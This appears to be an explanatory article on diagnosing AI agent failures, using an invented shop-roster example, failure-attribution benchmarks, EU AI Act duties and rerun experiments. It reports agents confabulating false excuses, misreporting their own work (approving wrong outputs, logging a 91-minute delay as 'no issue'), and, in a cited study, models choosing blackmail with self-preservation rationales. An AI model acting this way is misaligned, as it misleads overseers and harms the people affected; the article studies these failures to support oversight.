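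A false explanation is persuasive because it describes something that could have happened. "Both employees had time off" would plausibly explain an empty shop, so a supervisor who asks only whether the story makes sense will accept it.

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the checklist into a new interface that linked each requirement to the relevant step and screenshot. They compared it with a version of the original interface, giving participants about five minutes per task. Participants who found an error found it faster with the new interface, in 230 seconds on average rather than 271. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the old one, which the researchers did not consider a meaningful difference.

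Participants made 48 judgements with each interface, half of them about wrong results. The published accuracy figures imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong results with either interface, so the small gain in accuracy came entirely from participants rejecting fewer correct results. Confidence among those who accepted wrong results did rise, from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale, but with so few people, the true size of that effect is very uncertain.

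The researchers marked the checklist by hand according to the agent's reasoning, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the interface showed a green tick. A clearer display of an agent's account can therefore make a false account more convincing, unless the ticks are based on something other than that account.

Many participants found the full record too long and repetitive to review, and one said it was hard to go back if they hadn't checked it immediately. In the second study, several wanted to know why the agent had not done something. In the third, three suggested a chat window where they could ask the agent to justify itself, which would take much less time than reading the record. But when asked about an omission, the agent would give the same kind of answer that led the shop owner to adopt a new leave policy and left the roster blank.

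### How likely the explanation is to be true

How far to trust an explanation depends on how common the stated cause is and how often the agent names it wrongly. In an example with invented figures, staff leave causes 10% of the shop's staffing failures. The agent blames leave for 90% of the failures that leave caused and 30% of those with other causes.

Out of 1,000 failures, leave caused 100, and the agent correctly blames leave for 90 of them. Something else caused the other 900, and the agent wrongly blames leave for 270 of those. It therefore blames leave 360 times and is right 90 times:

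0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.27) = 25%

Three in four of the agent's statements about leave are false, even though it recognises nine in ten of the real cases. Failures with other causes are nine times as common, so an agent that blames leave for even a moderate share of them gives more wrong answers than right ones. The table shows the effect of lowering that share.

| Leave blamed when something else was the cause | True statements per 1,000 failures | False statements per 1,000 failures | Chance that the explanation is true |
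|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90 | 270 | 25% |
| 20% | 90 | 180 | 33% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 5% | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 1% | 90 | 9 | 91% |

Improving the agent's recognition of real leave cases would help the owner much less than having it say "I don't know" when it has no evidence. If it blamed leave every time leave was the cause, but still did so in 30% of the other failures, the chance that leave was the cause when the agent blamed it would rise only from 25% to 27%.

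The calculation also shows how believing the agent distorts later judgements. Suppose the owner keeps a tally of the agent's explanations without ever checking them. She will attribute 36% of the failures to leave, when it actually caused 10%. If she then uses 36% as her starting estimate, she will calculate a 63% chance that the next explanation that gives leave as the cause is true, although the real chance is still 25%.

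Saved explanations can have a similar effect on the agent. If its notes are full of entries about leave and it starts to blame leave for 60% of the failures that have other causes, the chance that an explanation blaming leave is true drops to 14%. To estimate these rates for a real agent, the owner needs a set of past failures whose causes she has established from records rather than from the agent's own explanations.

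### Who has to answer for the mistake

An owner who disciplines an employee over an imaginary absence can't pass the responsibility to the agent, because the agent does not employ anyone. At Andon Market, as Business2Community notes, Andon Labs is the formal employer, and its staff reviewed Luna's recommendation before carrying out the dismissal. The account does not establish whether the dismissal was lawful.

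Business2Community advises employers to keep a record of the policy that applied, the information the system reviewed, its recommendation and the notes from the human review. It also advises recording any manager's request that the system reassess someone, because such prompts can shape the result, and letting people dispute information before a decision becomes final. The same advice applies to an agent's explanations. If the owner asked "was somebody off?", the record should include her question with the answer, because the question may have led to that answer. The two employees could have corrected the mistake in a minute if she had asked them.

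The European Union's AI Act sets legal duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively, which includes being able to interpret its output, disregard it and stop the system. Overseers should also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor how the systems operate, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

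These duties address only some of the harm. Automatic logs give the supervisor something to compare with the agent's explanation. But if logs are kept for six months and a false reason stays in the agent's memory for longer, the log that would refute it may be gone by the time somebody questions it. Awareness of automation bias may not be enough either. One of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants admitted to switching off mentally when using such systems, and others raised concerns about the agent's process but decided not to check.

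Whether staff scheduling counts as high-risk depends on how the system assigns work. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* explains that the employment category covers decisions about working terms, promotion and termination, performance monitoring, and task allocation based on a person's behaviour or traits. According to Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* (2026), the European Commission's draft examples class a shift scheduler as high-risk if it uses signals such as punctuality or ratings. A tool that only compiles attendance data is exempt, but a system that profiles people, for instance by automatically evaluating their reliability, cannot use the exemption.

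A program that fills a roster using only opening hours and stated availability is therefore probably outside the category, but a manager like Luna, which also issued warnings for lateness and recommended a dismissal, would probably fall within it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat linked components and actions that together serve a high-risk purpose as one system, so a provider could not avoid the rules by separating the roster from the warnings. Adding a human reviewer would not change the classification.

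Saved explanations blur the line between simple scheduling and allocating work by individual behaviour. If an agent saves the false explanation that "both employees tend to take Saturdays off" and schedules accordingly, it is allocating work by behaviour that never happened. One such note would not make a simple scheduler high-risk, because classification depends on the purpose the provider intends, but the employees would still lose shifts.

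These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in June the European Parliament backed a delay by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (*Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading*, 2026). The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July, and the National Law Review reports that the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, is 2 December 2027. The Commission published its guidelines for consultation in May 2026 and could also change them before adopting a final version.

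The Act also applies to companies outside the EU when their system's output is used inside it, according to Faegre Drinker. That would not normally include a shop in San Francisco. The Act could cover Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, if the café's agent manages staff in the ways the category covers.

### The case for asking anyway

An explanation that is usually false can still save time. In the example above, leave causes 10% of all failures but 25% of those the agent blames on leave. Suppose the leave calendar takes two minutes to check and settles whether leave was the cause, while a full investigation takes an hour. If the owner checks the calendar first whenever the agent blames leave, she spends 2 + 0.75 × 60 = 47 minutes on average. Without the agent's explanation, checking the calendar first would lead to an average of 2 + 0.9 × 60 = 56 minutes.

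The owner also learns something when the agent doesn't blame leave. The agent names another cause, or none, in 640 of the 1,000 failures, and leave caused only ten of those 640. In these cases, the owner can skip the calendar and look for another cause.

These savings depend on her treating the answer as a lead, and on the lead being quick to check. If the agent invents an event on a backend server or claims to have panicked, she has nothing to look up. Even a calendar can mislead her if she looks only for evidence that supports the answer. If one employee happened to have that Saturday off, she may stop checking, even though the other was available and the roster was blank for both.

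People who defend asking agents to explain their failures can also point out that human staff rationalise, as the participants in the choice blindness experiment did. A human manager who forgot the roster might also say that everyone was on leave, perhaps to avoid blame. The argument is that if owners manage human staff despite such explanations, they can manage agents in the same way.

That argument is right that false reasons are not unique to machines, but it is weaker on how owners cope with them. Over months or years, an owner learns which colleagues' explanations are reliable, and so forms a rough estimate of each person's false-blame rate. An estimate for an agent may become inaccurate when somebody changes its model (as Andon Labs may have done with Luna), its instructions or the way the software shortens its history.

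A human manager whose excuse is shown to be false will usually remember the embarrassment and check the calendar next time. But an agent may begin its next session with no record of the correction, or with the original false reason still in its notes.

Human excuses also tend to vary. If the managers of ten shops independently report that staff leave caused a closure, the chain's owner has fairly good evidence of a problem with leave. If ten copies of one model report it, they may all be drawing on the same general idea of why shops end up empty. If she treated their answers as independent, she would change the leave policy in all ten shops on weak evidence.

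In one respect the agent is much easier to supervise than a person, because the owner can save every message it reads and a record of every action it takes. She therefore has much less reason to rely on its explanation of why the roster was blank. With a human manager, she can seldom find out what the manager saw and thought on Friday afternoon, and often has to accept the explanation.

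## Finding the cause from records

If the owner has saved what the agent read and did, she can look for the cause of the empty Saturday without relying on the agent's account of it. The investigation has six steps:

1. Preserve the trace before asking the agent anything.
2. Build a timeline from records that the agent did not write.
3. Split the agent's explanation into separate claims.
4. Check each claim against the records.
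5. Find the earliest step at which a different action would have prevented the failure.
6. Mark the cause as unknown if the records do not settle it.

Before asking the agent why it failed, the owner should copy the logs, the agent's files and the current context window to a place where the agent cannot write, because a question can destroy evidence. The question and answer take up room in the context window, and on a long job they may trigger a compaction that removes text the agent had when it failed. An agent with tools might also respond by filling in the blank roster or saving "both employees on leave" in its notes, and the owner would then find a completed roster and a note that did not exist on Saturday morning. If the agent is still doing damage, she should stop it before copying anything.

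### The empty Saturday in the log

In this invented log, the owner finds the shop shut at 13:00 on Saturday, copies the records, and questions the agent at 13:20.

| Time | Record | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Mon 09:12 | Message server | The owner tells the agent to post the weekend schedule by noon on Friday. |
| Mon 09:13 | Agent's own text | "To do: post weekend schedule by Fri noon." |
| Thu 16:40 | Agent software | Compaction. The old text contains the to-do line. The new summary lists a supplier's invoice, the window display and a faulty card reader, but no schedule. |
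| Fri 09:05 | Agent's chain of thought | "Nothing outstanding for the weekend. I'll finish the invoice." |
| Fri 09:05–18:00 | Tool log | 31 calls: 19 to email, 8 to the accounts and 4 to the stock list. None to the calendar. |
| Sat 10:00–13:00 | Door sensor and time clock | The door stays shut and nobody clocks in. |
| Sat 13:20 | Message server | The owner asks why nobody was in. |
| Sat 13:21 | Message server | The agent answers: "Both employees had time off, so there was nobody to open the shop." |

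The agent wrote some of these records itself, including the to-do line, the summary and Friday's reasoning. Those entries are good evidence of what text the model could read at the time, but poor evidence of what happened in the shop. For that, the owner relies on the door sensor, the time clock and the tool log, which other software writes as things happen.

Chat messages and clock-in records can give different times for the same arrival. Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* quotes a message in which Luna told a late employee that the store would open when they arrived, at about 10:45. The employee clocked in at 11:08, so an investigator with only the chat might put the arrival 23 minutes too early.

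The records' timestamps also have to be in the same time zone. Many logs use universal time, which is seven or eight hours ahead of California, so an event on Friday evening in a California shop can be dated Saturday.

The agent's answer is one sentence, but it makes several claims, and the owner can check each of them.

| Claim | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The first employee had Saturday off | The leave record has no request or approval for that day | False |
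| The second employee had Saturday off | The leave record has no request or approval for that day | False |
| Time off is why nobody was on the schedule | The calendar's change history shows that nobody created, edited or deleted an entry for Saturday | False |
| The agent had looked into it (implied) | The tool log has no call between the question and the answer | Unsupported |

The leave record covers only formal leave, and an employee might have arranged a day off in conversation, so the owner asks both employees. They say they were free and had been waiting for the schedule. The records also rule out two other explanations. The calendar history contains no deletion, so nobody scheduled the employees and then removed them, and the tool log contains no attempt by the agent to add them, so the calendar did not fail to save an entry.

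An agent's claim that sounds like an excuse is still worth checking, because something other than the agent sometimes causes the failure. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) collected 100 failed runs by tool-using agents and set 12 aside because the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure.

### The earliest step that mattered

To find where the failure began, the owner works backwards from Saturday. At 10:05 on Saturday, the agent could have noticed that nobody had clocked in and then phoned an employee, but the shop would still have opened late. Posting the schedule on Friday would have prevented the failure. A summary on Thursday that kept the to-do line probably would have prevented it too.

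Posting the schedule on Monday would also have worked, but waiting was not a mistake, because the deadline was Friday. An investigator therefore has to look for the earliest error, not the earliest point at which things could have gone differently. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) likewise defines the "mistake step" as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the system to fail. In the shop, that step is Thursday's compaction.

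The repair depends on which day the owner blames. An owner who blames Friday might add a rule that the agent must open the calendar every Friday morning. That would protect the roster, but the next compaction could still drop another instruction, such as one about paying rent. An owner who blames Thursday would keep all standing instructions in a file that the software adds to the context window after every compaction.

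The log leaves some questions open. It shows that the instruction disappeared before the agent failed to act on it, but not that the agent would have acted on it otherwise. In the earlier invented figures, the agent left the roster blank in 5% of cases with the instruction in its context window and 90% without it. If those rates applied here, the share of blank rosters that the instruction would have prevented is at least:

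(0.90 − 0.05) / 0.90 ≈ 94%

The rest, up to 6%, would have happened anyway. A log of one Saturday contains neither rate, so the owner can get them only by rerunning the agent.

The log also doesn't show why the summary left out the schedule, or why the agent mentioned time off instead of admitting that it didn't know. Confabulation is the kind of false explanation that best fits the saved context window. The window contains no messages about leave from which the agent could have drawn a wrong conclusion, and nothing about the missing schedule that would have contradicted its answer.

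The owner can now write a finding that separates what she knows from what she infers. The agent never scheduled anyone, and neither employee was on leave. The instruction left the context window on Thursday, which is probably why the agent scheduled no one. The reason the summary left out the instruction is unknown.

If the software had not saved the text from before the compaction, she would have had to mark the cause of the omission itself as unknown. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Boss Fires Employee for Being Late 17 Out of 23 Shifts*, Andon Labs considers poor memory one of the biggest causes of Luna's mistakes, with information sometimes falling out of its working context. It is therefore sensible to check for lost context first. But a supervisor who records it as the cause of every unexplained failure is giving a common reason in place of the actual one, as the agent did with time off.

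### What to keep before anything goes wrong

The owner could investigate only because the software had kept the necessary records. The most basic of these is a log of every tool call and its result. Without the results, the log might show that the agent opened the leave record last week but not what the record contained. The log must also be complete to establish that the agent failed to do something. If some calls go unrecorded, the absence of a calendar call on Friday doesn't show that the agent never made one. The software that carries out the calls should write the log, and the agent should not have permission to edit it.

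Each compaction needs its own record, with the time and the full text before and after. Without both texts, the owner could not have compared the old to-do list with the new summary. Storing only the latest summary is especially risky because that summary looks like a history of the job.

The trace should also identify the exact model, its instructions and the version of the software around it. Recording the model version next to each action would settle conflicts like the one over which Claude model recommended the dismissal at Andon Market. A supervisor could also check whether the model explaining an action is the one that took it.

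Standard formats for recording agent runs already exist. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) contains 148 agent traces in OpenTelemetry, an open standard for software logs that divides a run into "spans". Each span covers one operation, such as a call to a model or a tool. The traces contain 1,987 spans, 575 of which have at least one error.

The owner needs to keep the trace for at least as long as a false reason saved in the agent's memory file can influence the agent, even if the legal minimum is shorter.

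### Reasons written at the time

The trace should also include the agent's reasoning from before an action, which is better evidence than an explanation given afterwards. In the shop, the agent wrote "Nothing outstanding for the weekend" about 25 hours before the shop failed to open. The agent cannot have written this to excuse a closure that had not happened yet, and the wording of the owner's later question cannot have influenced it. This reasoning may also have contributed to the omission, whereas the agent's answer about time off cannot have, because it came afterwards.

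Friday's sentence is also evidence against the later explanation. If the agent had left the roster blank because of leave, it would probably have mentioned leave somewhere in its reasoning that week, but it did not.

Reasoning that an agent writes before it acts can still be wrong. In the grid experiments by Okcu and colleagues, the agent had usually settled on its move long before it stated one. An agent may also write one thing and do another. In one of the TRAIL traces, the agent wrote that it would call its search agent with a detailed task, but its code only printed the task, an error that Deshpande and colleagues rated as high impact. MAST, a classification of failures in multi-agent systems by Cemri and colleagues (2025), has a separate entry for this mismatch, which *LumiMAS* (2025) describes as an inconsistency between reasoning and behaviour.

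The shop's agent may write "Nothing outstanding for the weekend" every Friday, whether or not it has checked. The owner can look at what it wrote on earlier Fridays. If it used the same words in weeks when it then posted the schedule, she can learn little from them about this week.

For many omissions there is no earlier reasoning to find, and the owner has to rely on the calls the agent did not make.

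### A 91-minute delay with "no issue"

An agent's log entries are also written at the time, but they can mislead in another way, by giving the agent's judgement in place of a fact that a supervisor needs. In a July 2026 entry reported by News Anyway, Luna logged a 91-minute delay in opening the shop as "no issue". A supervisor can check the 91 minutes against a time clock, but "no issue" is Luna's judgement.

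The entry could also mislead Luna if it later uses the log to judge how reliable the employee is. According to Mint, Luna's attendance policy allowed a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days. An agent that counts late arrivals from its own entries could miss that threshold because it had logged one of them as no issue. Relying on its own entries could also hurt an employee if the agent had logged "late" for someone who arrived on time.

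An agent's entry is much more useful when it points to a record that somebody else can check. Luna wrote one like this on another occasion, when an employee left the shop during a shift. Luna gave the time, 16:10, and noted that the front-door camera showed the store empty with the door open. Mint quotes Luna calling this "a significant performance issue", which is again a judgement, but a supervisor could open the recording from 16:10 and make up her own mind.

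Agents are also unreliable at checking their own work. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) used MAST to classify the failures in its agents' runs, including "incorrect verification", in which an agent approves a wrong output. With Gemini 3 Flash, this occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, it occurred in 94% of failed runs and 50% of successful ones. Since most failed runs with both models contained a mistaken approval, a supervisor has little reason to stop looking when an agent records that it checked its work and found no problems.

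### How well automated tools find the failing step

Deshpande and colleagues paid annotators with experience in software engineering and debugging, who needed 30 to 40 minutes for each TRAIL trace. The traces from research tasks averaged about 287,000 tokens, and the longest had 7.5 million. Because reading traces takes so long, researchers are testing whether language models can read a failed run and identify the step that caused the failure, a task they call failure attribution.

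Zhang and colleagues released the best-known test, Who&When, in 2025. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* describes it as containing 184 failed runs from two multi-agent systems built on GPT-4o. For each run, a tool has to name the agent responsible for the failure and the decisive step. "Agent accuracy" is the share of runs in which the tool names the right agent, and "step accuracy" is the share in which it names the right step.

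Naming the failing step is harder than naming the agent, partly because there are more steps than agents. Suppose four agents take ten steps each. A tool that picks a step at random has a 1 in 40 chance of finding the failing step, but a 1 in 4 chance of picking a step by the right agent. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* points out that a tool can name the wrong step and still get credit for the agent, because one agent may act many times in a run. When there is only one agent, as in the shop, naming it gives no information about the failure.

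The step that caused the failure may also look harmless. Thursday's summary looks normal, and the missing line can only be found by comparing it with the older text, whereas the empty shop on Saturday is obvious. A tool that looks for the worst moment in a run will therefore tend to pick a consequence of the error.

Researchers do not even define the step in quite the same way. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) describes it as the point at which the failure becomes unrecoverable. In the shop, the earliest error came on Thursday, but the agent could have recovered at any time on Friday, so the two definitions give different answers. Some benchmarks soften the problem by accepting near misses. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports an additional score that counts a prediction as correct if:

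|predicted step − true step| ≤ δ

where δ is a fixed number of steps.

Models have done poorly on these tests. *AgenTracer* reports that leading reasoning models are generally less than 10% accurate at the task. It trains a small model on runs with planted errors and on failed runs replayed with changes. On Who&When, the small model beat much larger ones, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, by up to 18.18%. In *Scope Delineation Before Localization*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) have a model first narrow the search to one part of the run and then look for the step within it. They report improvements of up to 24.27% in step accuracy over earlier methods. Both figures are the largest gain over another method, so neither shows how often a supervisor could rely on the answer.

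TRAIL instead requires a tool to find every error in a trace, including those that did not decide the outcome. Its traces contain 841 errors, or between five and six per trace. The tool gets separate scores for naming the types of error and for locating them, and a joint score for getting both right. The best model in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a joint score of 18% on research tasks and 5% on programming tasks. It scored 55% and 24% for location alone, so it often found the right place without correctly identifying what had gone wrong. Models did worse on longer traces.

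TRAIL's "context handling failures", in which an agent fails to retain context or instructions, closely resemble the shop's error. Nearly every model scored zero at detecting them, and the best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 0.18 out of 1. TRAIL has few examples of its rarer error types, and developers have since replaced all of these models, so the exact scores are a poor guide to the tools of late 2026. But TRAIL provides no evidence that a tool can be relied on to find a lost instruction without help.

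More recent results appear better. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then injecting an error. It includes only runs in which the injected error turned success into failure, according to *ReCast* (2026), so the true cause of each failure is known. *CoEvo-RSI* leaves out the single-agent runs because attribution on them is "nearly saturated", meaning that tools have almost no room left to improve.

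Injected errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in *Who&When Pro* that can give away the answer. It also tested a simple classifier that reads one turn at a time on AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes injected errors with failures that agents produced on their own. The classifier tied with GPT-4.1 because it did better on the injected errors and worse on the natural ones, so a different mix would have put one of them ahead. A dropped instruction is a natural failure, and this kind of classifier cannot recognise it because doing so requires comparing texts from different days.

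*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) had three people annotate each of 486 runs that had failed naturally. In the shorter runs, which averaged 29 steps, at least two annotators agreed on a usable label 98.2% of the time. In the programming runs, which averaged 120 steps, they did so 91.9% of the time, leaving about one run in twelve without a majority. People therefore agree with each other far more often than tools succeed, but an owner who reads a long trace alone and cannot settle on a step may have a run on which even three readers would not reach a majority.

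In the shorter runs, 46.3% of the critical errors conflicted with the run's history, and most of the others conflicted with the task. Checking each action against what came earlier is therefore worthwhile, even when the action looks reasonable by itself.

MAST, the classification by Cemri and colleagues, helps identify what kind of failure occurred, but not the step at which it began. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it draws on 1,642 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks and sorts failures into 14 types. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) summarises its three categories as faults in system design, breakdowns between agents, and inadequate checking of results. An owner can use the 14 types as a list of possibilities to rule out. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that one type is loss of conversation history, and checking for it would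 have directed her to Thursday's compaction.

A tool that names a step as the cause of a failure may also give a reason, which is another after-the-fact explanation by a language model. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tests such reasons by having GPT-5.1 score them from 1 to 10 against human annotations. A supervisor has no human annotations for a new failure, so she has to split the tool's reason into claims and check each one, as she did with the agent's explanation.

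She can still save time by asking a tool for the five most suspicious steps instead of one answer, since reading five steps takes a few minutes and reading the whole trace may take half an hour or more. The agent's own explanation is best left out of what she gives the tool, because a claim like "both employees had time off" may lead the tool to look for the leave request.

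## Testing an explanation by running the task again

An explanation can fit every record and still be wrong about the cause. Suppose the owner tells the agent that neither employee was on leave. The agent then says her instruction was ambiguous, because "post the weekend schedule" could have meant publishing one she would write herself. Her message can be read both ways, and the agent never wrote a schedule. But the records can't show whether it would have written one if she had been clearer.

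Her timeline points to a rival cause, the to-do note that compaction dropped on Thursday. After that, the wording of the instruction could no longer affect the agent directly. It could still have mattered on Thursday itself, if the model left a vague instruction out of the summary but would have kept a precise one. To find out, the owner has to rerun the agent from a saved point, with the vague wording and without it, and compare how often it fails:

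effect of the wording = p(failure | context then) − p(failure | same context, clear wording)

The claim about time off needed no such test, because the leave record had already refuted it.

### Setting up the reruns

The owner restores the agent to its state at 16:39 on Thursday, a minute before the compaction. Friday would be too late, because by then the instruction and the note are no longer in the context window. She loads the text and files as they were at 16:39, uses the same model version and settings, and leaves out everything from Saturday, including the agent's explanations.

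She also replaces the email, calendar and accounts with copies of them as they were on Thursday. Otherwise a rerun could send a real order to a supplier, or tell the employees to work on a weekend that has already passed.

The reruns have three conditions:

- In the unchanged condition, everything is as it was on Thursday.
- In the clear-wording condition, Monday's message tells the agent to choose who works on Saturday and Sunday and to enter their shifts in the calendar by noon on Friday. The agent writes its to-do line again in reply, because the old line repeats the vague wording.
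- In the restored-note condition, the message stays vague. If the new summary leaves out the to-do line, the owner puts it back in the agent's original words.

She decides in advance to count a run as failed if, at noon on Friday, the calendar copy shows nobody on Saturday's shift. She also fixes the number of runs at 20 per condition, because if she stopped as soon as the results looked convincing, they could be due to chance.

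### Results from 60 runs

The results below are invented. Each interval is a 95% confidence interval calculated with Newcombe's method, which suits small samples. If the experiment were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the resulting intervals would contain the true difference.

| Condition | Runs that missed the schedule | Reduction from the unchanged condition | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
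| Unchanged | 15 of 20 (75%) | | |
| Clear wording | 14 of 20 (70%) | 5 points | −22 to 31 points |
| Restored note | 2 of 20 (10%) | 65 points | 35 to 81 points |

Restoring the note greatly reduced the failures. Even the low end of the interval is a 35-point reduction, which is good evidence that losing the note causes missed schedules in this set-up. The agent posted the schedule in 18 of those 20 runs even though the instruction was as vague as before, so vague wording alone seldom causes the failure.

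Clarifying the wording made almost no difference to the failure rate, so the result doesn't support the agent's explanation. But the interval includes a reduction of 31 points, so the wording may still have contributed. If the true failure rates were 75% and 70%, the owner would need about 1,250 runs per condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. She can already conclude that the note matters more, because the failure rate was 60 points lower with the note restored than with clear wording (interval 30 to 77 points).

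She would have learned very little from a single rerun. The unchanged agent posted the schedule in a quarter of its runs, so one success after she clarified the wording could easily have been luck.

Adding any line might also have helped, for instance by changing how the agent read the summary. A fourth condition with an unrelated line of the same length would test that.

### Do stated reasons affect what models do?

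*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) applies the same logic to the reasons that models give in their chain of thought. In one scenario, an agent can blackmail a man over an affair. Models that choose blackmail sometimes write that they want to preserve themselves, as in "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". The paper tests whether such sentences influence the decision.

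They took 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail from each of four models. They cut each one just before a given sentence and had the model write the rest again 100 times, a method called resampling. A model often returns to an idea that the researchers have removed, so their stricter measure uses only the continuations in which the idea never reappears:

importance of a sentence = D[p(outcome | idea absent throughout) ‖ p(outcome | sentence present)]

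D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and equals zero if they are identical. For sentences about self-preservation, it was only about 0.001 to 0.003. Changing the probability of one of two possible outcomes from 50% to 54% gives a divergence of about 0.003. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had more influence. Macar and colleagues suggest that the sentences about self-preservation are mostly rationalisations.

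An investigator who read only the chain of thought would probably have named self-preservation as the motive. The result comes from one scenario and four models, so it doesn't show that stated motives are generally irrelevant.

*Thought Anchors* (2025) applies resampling to models' correct and incorrect solutions. It concludes that the models' reasoning is structured more around sentences that organise the work than around individual calculation steps. In the shop's log, "Nothing outstanding for the weekend. I'll finish the invoice" organises the work in this way, so it is a good candidate for a test.

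How an experimenter changes the text also affects the result. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into the chain of thought. Sentences they wrote by hand or took from other contexts changed the rate of blackmail very little. Sentences the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects, and some stopped the blackmail completely. The handwritten sentences often read as out of place, and the model ignored them or soon wrote something that overrode them. A supervisor who pastes in her own reminder and sees no change may therefore wrongly rule out a real cause, which is why the shop owner restores the note in the agent's original words.

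The point where the rerun starts also matters, because a cause can already have influenced the text before that point. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as that a professor favoured a certain answer. They chose 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of hinted answers by at least 10 percentage points, and for each they picked a chain of thought that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied the opening sentences of that reasoning into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish.

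The more of the reasoning they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, even though the hint was gone. The rate usually rose gradually, and no single sentence caused the increase. Removing a suspected cause halfway through a task can therefore make it look harmless, because its influence remains in what the model has already written.

### Testing a diagnosis of an agent's failure

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) automates this kind of test for systems in which several agents work together. A language model divides the record of a failed run into attempts, each of which starts with a new plan. For each attempt, it proposes which step was faulty and writes a correction to the plan or to an instruction. The software then restores the saved state, makes the correction and runs the rest of the task three times.

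Ma and colleagues count a diagnosis as validated if at least two of the three runs succeed. They count it as refuted if the agents carry out the correction in at least two runs but make little progress. Across three sets of web research tasks, they tested 234 diagnoses made by GPT-4o. Reruns validated 49, partially validated 16 and refuted 46. The other 123 were inconclusive.

One diagnosis, based on a plausible reading of the log, was that a browsing agent had failed to find a data file about train passengers. The agent had in fact already opened the file. Running the task again showed that the diagnosis was wrong, because the agent opened the file when the software told it to and still failed the task.

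Many of the inconclusive results arose because the agents could not follow the correction. In one case, the correction was to jump to the references at the bottom of a page, but the agent had no tool for doing so and scrolled down one screen. After Ma and colleagues added such a tool and improved the handling of PDF files, corrections to the instructions solved three cases that had been inconclusive. A supervisor should check that a change took effect before concluding that it made no difference.

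The rule of two successes out of three is lenient, because it doesn't compare the corrected runs with unchanged ones. An agent like the one in the shop, which succeeds 25% of the time without any change, would pass by luck in about 16% of tests:

3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³ ≈ 0.16

Ma and colleagues compared their method, which changes the suspected step and reruns the task, with two others in which the system criticised its final answer and then tried to improve it. In one set of tasks, neither alternative fixed any of the 26 failed runs, whereas about 18% of the reruns with targeted corrections succeeded.

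### Luna's dismissal decision on seven models

After Luna recommended dismissing the employee who was often late, Andon Labs gave the same scenario to seven models, three times each. According to TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarised The Decoder's article, four models recommended dismissal every time and GPT-5.6 Terra never did. More capable models tended to recommend it more consistently. A user on X predicted that GPT-4o would not dismiss the employee, so Andon Labs tested it too. It recommended dismissal in 20% of runs.

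In a post that NDTV reproduces, Andon Labs wrote that "most models would have done the same". Four of seven models is a majority, but three runs per model are very few. A model that recommended dismissal 70% of the time would do so in all three runs about a third of the time.

Andon Labs varied the model and kept the scenario the same, so the replay can show an employer whether a different model would have made a different recommendation, but it can't explain Luna's decision. To explain the decision, Andon Labs would have to keep Luna's model and vary what the model was told.

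Luna gave a reason that Andon Labs could test in this way. In a message that Mint quotes, Luna first ruled out dismissal because there was "no prior formal step on file". It changed its recommendation after staff described earlier formal conversations, as we would expect if this was its real reason.

But another change in the same exchange was a staff member's message, "I want you to think about if this is really the right fit." The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US* reports that Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs told TIME this was "a leading question" that signalled the outcome he wanted.

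Researchers could separate the effect of the new information from that of the leading question by rerunning the task on Luna's own model under four conditions: the information alone, the leading question alone, both, and neither. If Luna held back because the formal step was missing, it should recommend dismissal more often with the information alone than with neither. If the leading question alone has the same effect, Luna's stated reason is at best incomplete.

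Andon Labs' replays of a hiring decision came closer to such a test. Luna was looking to replace a dismissed employee, and one applicant's record gave several reasons for concern. All 21 replays recommended hiring the applicant. When Andon Labs reminded the models how the dismissed employee had behaved, 18 of the 21 wanted to check references first. The reminder gave the same models more information, but it also reopened the question, and a model may revise its answer simply because it is asked again. Andon Labs could check this by asking again without mentioning the dismissed employee.

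### From failure rates to one particular Saturday

Reruns measure how often a failure occurs under given conditions, and the owner wants to know about a single Saturday. In the invented results, restoring the note cut the failure rate from 75% to 10%, so it would prevent about this share of the missed schedules in runs like hers:

(0.75 − 0.10) / 0.75 ≈ 87%

With only 20 runs per condition, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 97%. The original run may also have been one of the failures that the note would not have prevented, and no number of reruns can rule that out.

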